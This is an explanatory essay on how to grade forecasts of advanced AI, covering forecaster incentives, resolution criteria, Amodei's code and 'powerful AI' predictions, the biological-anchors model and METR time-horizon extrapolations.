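# How to judge forecasts of the transition to advanced AI, and the people who make them

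## What is being forecast, and who forecasts it

Forecasts of the transition to advanced AI are predictions about when computer systems will match human experts at intellectual work, how quickly firms and governments will adopt them, and how this will affect jobs, growth and security. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Governments now set policy and investors commit money based partly on these forecasts, although the predicted dates differ by decades.

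### Capability, deployment, transformation

Some of that disagreement arises because people give dates for different events but call them by the same name. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages. Capability existence is the first time a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include that ability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

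The gaps between the stages can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector arrived two to four decades after the first adopters. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old lags will hold for AI. (A count of users measures deployment, of course. It says little about whether anyone's output has changed.)

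A forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about how it will affect the economy, so the two predictions need to be graded separately. Suppose that in early 2025 someone predicted that by autumn 2026 AI would come close to a perfect score on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored) of very hard mathematics problems, and that the economy would show mass layoffs and surging growth. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts AI at 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, but finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far. The forecaster was therefore right about the mathematics and wrong about the economy, and the employment figures are evidence only against the economic prediction. The RAND review gives a similar example, in which a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030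 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both turn out to be correct.

### The forms a forecast takes

Public remarks are the loosest form of forecast. AI Forecast Ledger's anonymously compiled *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven forecasts, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. That claim at least had a deadline. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which is nearly impossible to falsify because of the word "could".

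A probability is a stricter kind of forecast. It is a number from 0% to 100% for how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for such probabilities. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. Someone who means 60% should accept a bet that risks $3 to win $2, and also thinks there is a 40% chance that the event won't happen.

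A forecaster can answer a "when" question with a distribution, which spreads the probability over many dates. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, publishes one for *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). In early 2025 it showed a 25% chance that such a system would arrive by October 2026, 50% by April 2030, 75% by April 2038, and a 1.7% chance that it would arrive after 2199. A headline that gives only "2030" reports the median and leaves out the rest of the distribution.

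A quantitative model derives its date from stated assumptions. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses one to forecast the arrival of what it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, favour a method that starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how long the result takes to double, and calculate when continued doubling would bring the uplift to the Automated Coder level. In an invented example, an uplift of 1.5 minus one is 0.5, and three doublings raise that to 4, which means a fivefold speed-up. If each doubling takes six months, this takes a year and a half. Readers who disagree with the doubling time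 can substitute their own.

Finally, a scenario is a dated story of how events unfold. The best known is Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues' *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025 after more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sketches several futures for policymakers and rates each on six axes, including adoption, displacement of workers and security. A scenario shows how events are linked, but each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. Its dates may also differ from its writers' median forecasts. Todd points out that *AI 2027* followed the path its writers thought most likely, which reached its milestones earlier than their median dates.

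### Median, calibration, base rate, baseline

The median of one person's date forecast is the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. The median of a group's forecasts is the middle answer. If five people say 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100, the median is 2035, but the average is about 2049 because the 2100 answer raises it.

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten. Even a good forecaster will therefore sometimes look foolish, because predictions made at 95% should fail about one time in twenty.

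A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. If six of a company's last ten products came out after the announced date, the base rate for lateness is 60%, and a sensible forecast for the eleventh starts there.

A baseline forecast is a mechanical rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a skilled forecaster should beat. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, so the "no change" baseline for the end of the year is also 1.5 hours. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and if the 80%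 horizon grew at that pace, it would reach roughly 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median LEAP expert also forecast 3.4 hours, which added nothing to the trend baseline.

### The forecasters

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reviews forecasts from five groups of experts and finds none of them especially reliable. Each group knows something the others don't, and most have something to gain from being believed.

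AI company leaders see unreleased models and internal measurements before outsiders do. They also need capital, and the expectation of powerful AI attracts it. The Economist suspected that some of the grandest claims came with "at least one eye on marketing", in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. Sarma and colleagues see circularity in treating the companies' huge spending as backing for their forecasts, because the firms that invest the most often make the boldest claims. They add that some firms may spend mainly for fear that a rival will get there first. None of this makes the claims false, and Todd judges that the leaders have been only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months.

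AI researchers who answer surveys know how the systems work and where they fail. Few have practice in forecasting, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, which by most definitions hasn't happened yet. In older surveys and predictions, people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of the year they were asked, though the evidence for this comes from a small dataset. People who chose AI as a career may also be inclined to believe in it.

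Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. They have little at stake beyond their reputation for accuracy. What they bring is a method: find a base rate, then adjust it slightly for what is special about the case. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the writer Scott Alexander, raises the possibility that this method does worse on AI than reasoning from one big idea, such as the regularity with which models improve as developers add computing power. (Alexander also rewrote the text of *AI 2027* in its final style, so he is no neutral party.)

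Crowd platforms such as Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold react to news faster than a yearly survey, but their users may be disproportionately technologists. Where users bet real money, a wealthy trader with shares in AI companies could move the price of a thinly traded question to support a particular story about AI. Few people also want to tie up money for decades in a bet on a distant date.

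The scenario writers at the AI Futures Project have thought through the mechanics of AI-driven research in more detail than almost anyone, but they are also campaigners. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) accompany their newest and earliest dates with an urgent call to pause or slow frontier development. People who sincerely see danger coming will call for action, but a group with a cause can also come to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting that cause, and an outsider cannot easily tell which has happened.

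Economists know how earlier technologies spread and how long their effects took to show in national statistics. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and colleagues asked 69 economists about growth, alongside AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a post on the blog Klement on Investing, reports that even if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year, and suggests that they may be talking up their own business. The economists have less at stake, but their evidence comes from technologies that could not help people adopt them.

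Sceptical academics disagree with the optimists on different points. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, argues that today's language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan. He promotes a rival design, so he has a stake of his own. Even so, he said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though it could take much longer, which is not an especially late forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect the delay to come mainly from slow adoption, so their view is compatible with quite fast progress in the laboratory.

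The newest forecasters are AI systems in which a program guides a language model through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which one such system, from the company FutureSearch, was asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. According to Astral Codex Ten, such systems now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It is still unclear whether they can forecast AI itself, and the companies that sell them have a strong incentive to publicise their successes. FutureSearch also supplied forecasts for *AI 2027*, so the company and the scenario are not fully independent sources.

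### The dates on offer in late 2026

The most recent forecasts for something like human-level AI range from 2027 to mid-century. One of the earliest dates comes from the investor Nathan Benaich, whose annual State of AI Report ended its list of predictions in October 2026 with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) notes in a Korean essay, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), that the report does not define AGI. The Metaculus date below comes from the copy of the question page in Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*.

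| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI for which a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than give it up | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| State of AI Report (Lee) | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
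| Dario Amodei (Sarma and colleagues) | January 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | Within one to two years |
| Metaculus users (Longterm Wiki) | March 2026 | First "general AI system" | September 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI, by a demanding definition | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the same definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
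| Surveyed AI researchers (Sarma and colleagues) | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| Surveyed AI researchers (Sarma and colleagues) | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

Averaging the last column would be a mistake, because its rows date different events under different conditions. The AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. LEAP defines AGI as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus uses different criteria, which Manifold's market of the same title sets out, including a two-hour conversation with judges who try to trip the machine up. The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the unconditional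 chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and the date with even odds is later than the table suggests.

Forecasters also change their dates. In April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* reported that the *AI 2027* team had moved their AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032. By November the same group expected a superhuman AI researcher, a slightly different milestone, in 2027, mostly because of a single METR report on the pace of work at Anthropic.

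Better definitions would remove part of the disagreement between forecasts. Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains even then among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data. A reader has to judge those remaining differences by examining how each forecaster reasons and how their earlier predictions turned out.

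## Turning a prediction into something that can be checked

Grading a forecast requires resolution criteria, which are written rules that specify what outcome would make it true or false, by what date and on whose data. Tournament questions include these criteria, but chief executives' remarks usually don't, so the reader has to write them, preferably before looking up what happened. Writing them takes six steps.

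1. Find the original wording and its date, in a transcript or on the forecaster's own page.
2. Set the paraphrases aside. Headlines tend to drop words such as "may", and one employee's opinion easily becomes the company's.
3. Name the measure, the threshold, the deadline and the judge.
4. List the readings under which the claim would be true and those under which it would be false.
5. Record any condition, such as "if current trends continue".
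6. Ask what should happen earlier if the forecast is on course. Otherwise nobody learns anything until the deadline.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed a 2016 prediction by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" and that people should stop training as radiologists. The ledger's measure is the number of American radiologists, which grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth shows Hinton's career advice was bad, but not how well software read scans in 2021, which is what he predicted. The ledger does publish its rule, its dated sources and a log of changed verdicts next to each grade, so readers can at least see the choice of measure and dispute it.

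### Ninety per cent of the code

The best-known prediction about AI and programming comes from an interview with Dario Amodei on 10 March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Amodei said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

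He was answering a question about jobs, and added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, choose its overall design and judge whether that design was secure. He expected programmers to become more productive as long as such tasks remained, but thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

Fortune (2025) quoted the hedged sentence correctly, but its photo caption had Amodei saying that AI "will" be writing all code in a year's time.

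The deadline for the 90% claim therefore fell between 10 June and 10 September 2025. The deadline for the "essentially all" claim was March 2026, but the word "may" makes that claim as hard to falsify as the "could" in Amodei's 2024 forecast. Only the 90% claim can be graded, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant, how to count it or who should judge.

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to check the claim that AI was writing 90% of code. He took the claim to be about Anthropic alone and counted merged lines, which are lines that engineers accept into a codebase that colleagues use or that may reach customers. From public statements and private conversations with staff, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of these lines across the company and about 90% on a minority of teams. Counting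 all code that was of any use, including scripts run once and thrown away, would bring the share closer to 90% than to 50%. Greenblatt doubts that most listeners thought of such scripts as part of "the code".

Amodei judged his prediction more favorably. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, he called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with, and journalists reported that answer. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

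Limiting the claim to Anthropic probably helps Amodei, since the company has a strong incentive to use its own product. Across the industry the shares were far lower. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, gives about 30% for Microsoft and cites a study in *Science* which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions American programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the true share would have to be more than double Claude's 40% for the prediction to hold.

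| Reading | Evidence | True by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | About 90% on a minority of teams (Redwood Research) | Probably |
| All of Anthropic, every useful line written | Closer to 90% than to 50% (Redwood Research) | Unclear |
| All of Anthropic, lines merged | About 50% in October 2025 (Redwood Research) | No |
| All companies, lines written | About 40% (The Information, from Claude) | No |
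| All companies, lines in production | 20–25% (The Information, from Claude) | No |

The ordinary meaning of the sentence is one of the last three rows, so "missed" is a fair grade, but it leaves out how large the miss was. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A footnote explains that the leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. It also calls the 80% figure conservative, because the company's system fails to attribute some of Claude's lines and because other programs generated some of the rest. Anthropic may therefore have passed 90% of merged lines by the spring of 2026, or may still have been a little short. Amodei was wrong about September but roughly right about the following year, at least for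 his own company. Someone who had expected the change to take a decade would have missed by much more.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

The deadline for Anthropic's larger prediction has not yet passed. In March 2025 the company sent recommendations to the White House's science and technology office. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, also by Greenblatt, compares the company's wordings of the prediction. Its blog post read "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", while the document it submitted said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as" that period. Both drew on the 2024 essay in which Amodei wrote "could".

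Greenblatt assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. Amodei's remarks in the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, from the same month, suggest a later date. He was "70 or 80 percent" confident that models would be as intelligent as Nobel laureates across many fields in "another two years, three years, maybe four years". That range runs from March 2027 to March 2029, so early 2027 is the start of it.

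"Powerful AI" also needs a definition that somebody could test. Amodei's description includes intellect above that of a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, the ability to do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, independent work on tasks lasting days or weeks, and enough computing power to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt turns this into three abilities:

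- It can do all or nearly all AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- It can do nearly all the remote scientific research and development of any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields.
- It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in America.

Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI systems "obviously don't seem capable of any of these" by the start of July 2027. This rule is careful but still ambiguous, because "any" could mean that the prediction fails if AI lacks even one of the abilities, or only if it lacks all three. He mostly resolves this by treating the first ability as the minimum, and he thinks that employees of AI companies, at least, could judge it fairly easily.

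Anthropic had published no milestones for 2026 beyond the claims about code, so Greenblatt derived some from the *AI 2027* scenario, which reaches about the right level of ability in September 2027. In October 2025 he judged the world to be four months behind the scenario, or about 27 months from that level at the scenario's pace. Anthropic's date of March 2027 left only about 17 months, so he shortened the rest of the scenario's timeline to roughly 60% of its length.

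| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Not the limiting factor | Does all or nearly all research engineering |
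| February 2027 | Not the limiting factor | Does all or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not the limiting factor | "Powerful AI" |

Greenblatt himself put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He expected December 2026 to look like the table's March 2026 row, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast. The trend in METR's time horizons pointed to 16-hour tasks at 50% success by the end of 2026, and he guessed the figure for real work inside a company would be half that, both far below what the table requires. He also expected a delay after AI learned to do most engineering, because the last few skills tend to be hard to automate and engineers who work ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A breakthrough could close the gap, but he thinks ones large enough to break the trend happen about once a decade.

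Progress in early 2026 was faster than he expected. Anthropic cites METR's finding that its model Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, a level the trend predicted for the end of the year. Halving that figure, as Greenblatt suggests, gives one working day, which matches the March row.

The later rows look much worse for the prediction. METR's tests could not measure tasks much longer than 16 hours, so they cannot show directly whether AI reached two-week tasks in June. But Anthropic's extrapolation that month put tasks of several days within AI's reach in 2026 and tasks of several weeks in 2027. On that schedule, the June milestone would arrive at least half a year late. In August Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the speed-up from AI coding at about 2x, which is also below the figure in the June row. The only figure in the prediction's favor comes from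 a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, in which the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

By September, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Amodei said that AI systems were starting to improve their successors, though not yet fully autonomously. The prediction remains open until July 2027 but will very probably fail. Greenblatt had said in advance that even if the June milestones arrived on time, he would raise his estimate only to about 15%. Progress seems to have been faster than his forecast but slower than the table. He had written that in this case he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and that Anthropic should expect it later.

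Amodei's dates have moved later. His 2024 essay gave 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* referred back to that essay with "As I wrote", but said powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", which means 2027 or 2028, or considerably further. By June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) called it likely if AI's scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. Because the phrase "a year or two" hardly changes, a reader could miss the delay without writing down the calendar dates.

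Forecasts by a company's staff should be recorded separately from the company's own. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that the Anthropic researcher Tao Lin expects broadly superhuman AI by roughly the end of 2027. Lin called this a personal forecast, so whether it proves right should not count for or against Anthropic.

### Conditions that no longer hold

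Some forecasts apply only under certain conditions. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, apply only if there is no deliberate slowdown. The group didn't make that clear until August 2026. Its earlier notes had implied that the forecasters allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none.

The probability of an event if nobody slows down can be very different from its overall probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and 20% if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Scoring the forecaster on the 60% whether or not anybody slows down would mistake a conditional forecast for an overall one.

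Suppose a forecast assumes no slowdown, but leading companies pause training for several months and the event doesn't happen by the deadline. The forecast hasn't failed, because its condition didn't hold, and nobody can rerun the year without the pauses. Subtracting the length of the pauses gives only a rough correction, since research can continue while training is on hold. If the event happens on time anyway, the forecaster deserves credit, because a slowdown is unlikely to have made it happen sooner. When companies pause, such a forecast can therefore succeed but not fail, so a list of its successes would overstate the forecaster's accuracy.

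Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls on the industry to improve AI more slowly, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope of gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The March 2025 blog post did not make its early 2027 forecast conditional on there being no slowdown. A slowdown could explain why the forecast failed, but it would still count as a failure, and Anthropic would have helped to cause it.

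A forecast that assumes no slowdown is easier to check if the forecaster says beforehand what counts as a slowdown (which companies, for how long) and publishes an unconditional probability beside the conditional one. Milestones due before the first slowdown can still be graded as usual.

### Questions that break

A question can also become impossible to resolve when an organisation stops issuing the rating it relies on. AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 asked about the risk ratings that OpenAI gave its own models, including a rating for persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it used for these ratings, so nobody could resolve the question. One more sentence in the question, giving a fallback source or a rule for cancelling it, would have covered this case.

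Other questions fail because their details are too exact. Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first "weakly general AI" will arrive, which requires a single system to pass four tests. The system must do well in a conversation test modelled on the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. It must score about 90% on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten SAT papers in training. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

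Each test seemed a sensible sign of generality when the question opened in 2020. But developers now train language models on much of the public web, which very probably includes more than ten SAT papers, and companies have little reason to spend money on an old video game. How the question resolves may depend on whether a moderator waives the SAT rule or a hobbyist runs the game, so the forecast's date is a poor guide to when AI will become "weakly general" in any sense that matters outside the question. AI Forecast Ledger still listed the forecast as pending in September 2026.

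### When the criterion is met and little else changes

That last example and the code prediction both support a common objection to this procedure, that precise criteria measure the wrong thing. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, marks the 90% claim "False in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. Greenblatt also thinks it is a poor measure. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, so its share of the lines can rise much faster than the useful output. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the lines, Anthropic's engineers would work less than twice as fast.

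A high share of AI-written code also doesn't mean fewer jobs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes Amodei as saying that with Claude writing 90% of the code "you need just as many software engineers", or perhaps more. Anyone who read the prediction as a forecast of mass redundancies would have been misled even if it had come true on time.

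The objection is right about lines of code, but a vaguer prediction would be no better. If Amodei had said only that AI would transform programming, everyone could now claim to have been right, and nobody would have noticed how weakly the share of code written by AI is related to employment. Someone who thinks that AI writing 90% of merged lines will halve the number of programmers should state that as a second forecast, with a date, and accept a separate grade for it.

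Using several measures with different faults also helps. Anthropic reports that by the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The staff's estimate of a fourfold gain measures productivity more directly, but METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Together, the figures suggest a large gain but don't establish its size. Greenblatt would rather have companies forecast which engineering tasks AI will complete unaided and how much it will speed up their engineers. Those forecasts would be more useful than a count of lines, although outsiders would have to rely on the companies for most of the data.

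## Models that project dates from computing power and capability trends

In most quantitative models of AI timelines, the modeller picks a measure of progress, decides what level of it would amount to advanced AI, and divides the remaining distance by the current rate of progress. Since the usual measures grow exponentially, modellers measure the distance in doublings or factors of ten. Published models add considerable complexity to this calculation, but most arguments about them concern what level counts as advanced AI and whether the rate will hold.

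### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote the "biological anchors" report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Her measure was effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses them. If researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with half the operations, effective compute doubles even if the hardware stays the same.

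Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation advanced AI would require. One anchor was the computing capacity of a human brain, and another was all the computation that animal brains had performed over the whole of evolution. She also varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years, and combined the results in a weighted average. Forecasters had used comparisons with the brain before, and the dates they reached had varied widely. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, but in 1999 he predicted 2040.

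GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander writes that advanced AI was estimated to need about 10^12 times as much computation, and that Cotra expected the computation used in training to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the increase would take 21.6 years (12 / log₁₀ 3.6), which gives a date of about 2042. Cotra's own median, which averaged over several estimates of the computation needed, was around 2050.

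Effective compute in fact grew about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander takes that figure from John Crox, who in 2025 used data from the research organisation Epoch AI to grade a model that Tom Davidson had built on Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson roughly predicted how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, so they more or less foresaw today's giant data centres. They ignored the possibility that companies would also train each model for longer. Their large error was underestimating algorithmic progress, the improvement in training methods, which they put at 30% a year when it was about 200%.

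Repeating the division with one correction at a time shows how much each error cost.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover the distance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6x | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Actual computing power, expected algorithmic progress | 4.7x | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Expected computing power, actual algorithmic progress | 8.3x | 13.1 | 2033 |
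| Both as they turned out | 10.7x | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone accounts for more than eight of the ten years. Davidson's full model, which also includes AI speeding up AI research, originally gave 2043, but Crox got 2030 from it using Epoch's figures.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on one study. Hernandez and Brown had retrained six image-recognition models, released from 2012 to 2019, until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. They found that the computation required halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered that rate, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like image recognition but could not yet aim at a system that would transform the economy. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks,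 and matching AlexNet had become easy. The study was therefore poor evidence about progress at the frontier, and Cotra's adjustment moved the estimate in the wrong direction. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this component than on any of the other three.

The anchors hardly affected the answer, though many critics found them the strangest part of the report. Alexander finds that keeping only the human brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same result, because the extreme anchors cancel out. He can't tell whether this was good design or luck. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained at the time that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. His main example was the assumption that chips would keep improving, which was not the source of the error, but he also mentioned algorithmic progress in passing.

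Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected to the whole method. He expected some new discovery to make the calculation irrelevant, as the aeroplane made forecasts from 1900 irrelevant. No such discovery has come. But he also argued that if existing methods needed until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier either way. That argument looks sound, and more careful estimates of the growth rates would not have accounted for it.

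Cotra gave readers tools to change her inputs, but her report put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research blamed this on the report's use of single values instead of ranges for core quantities such as algorithmic progress. When a forecaster does this, the resulting spread of dates leaves out her uncertainty about those values, even if she describes it candidly in the text.

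The corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion but hasn't come true yet. It still depends on the assumption that a brain's worth of computation is enough, which, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has demonstrated. They add that companies now keep many of their training methods secret, so it is harder for outsiders to measure the quantity that made the original forecast wrong.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

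Since 2025 forecasters have been able to extrapolate what AI systems can do, instead of what goes into them. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length after a time t is

T(t) = T0 × 2^(t/d)

where T0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time. To find when the horizon will reach a given length, divide that length by T0, work out how many doublings the ratio represents, and multiply by d.

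METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. METR's figures from January 2026 give a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 196 days for the period since 2019. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month after 338 days, in January 2027. At 196 days, it would take 745 days, until early 2028. The two dates come from the same graph and differ by 13 months only because the forecaster measures the trend from a different starting year.

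Requiring an 80% success rate makes the projected date later. The longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and it would have to double 6.8 times to reach a working month. If it grows at the same two rates, it would reach a month in December 2027 or December 2029.

METR's measurements cannot support an extrapolation of this length. METR fits an S-shaped curve to an AI system's success rate on tasks of increasing length and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works as long as the system fails many of the longer tasks. Once it passes most of them, the crossing point lies beyond the data, and its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few of the longest tasks. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Going from 12 hours to 16 takes only 0.4 of a doubling, so nobody can yet check whether the trend continues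 through nearly nine tenths of the doublings between 12 hours and a working month. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland called the set of tasks "basically saturated".

The measurements below 16 hours have faults too. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, pointed out that some of the human times are estimates and that the others count only people who finished the task. Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, adds that METR seems to have timed more skilled people on the longer tasks, and that a model can get better at some tasks but receive a shorter horizon because of how the curve is fitted. He doubts that these faults matter much. He worries more that each new set of longer tasks costs METR exponentially more to build and time, so the measurements might stop just when forecasters most need them.

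Forecasters also disagree about the time horizon an AI would need to reach each milestone. In the April 2025 model that accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, Nikola Jurkovic judged that an AI with an 80% horizon of 1.5 months could replace the best human coders, while Lifland thought it would need 10 years. Lifland later set the requirement at 125 years for the Automated Coder, a somewhat weaker milestone. The table uses a starting horizon of 1.5 hours and 167 working hours per month.

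| Horizon required, at 80% success | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 7.4 | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 10 years | 13.7 | 3.3 years | 7.4 years |
| 125 years | 17.4 | 4.2 years | 9.3 years |

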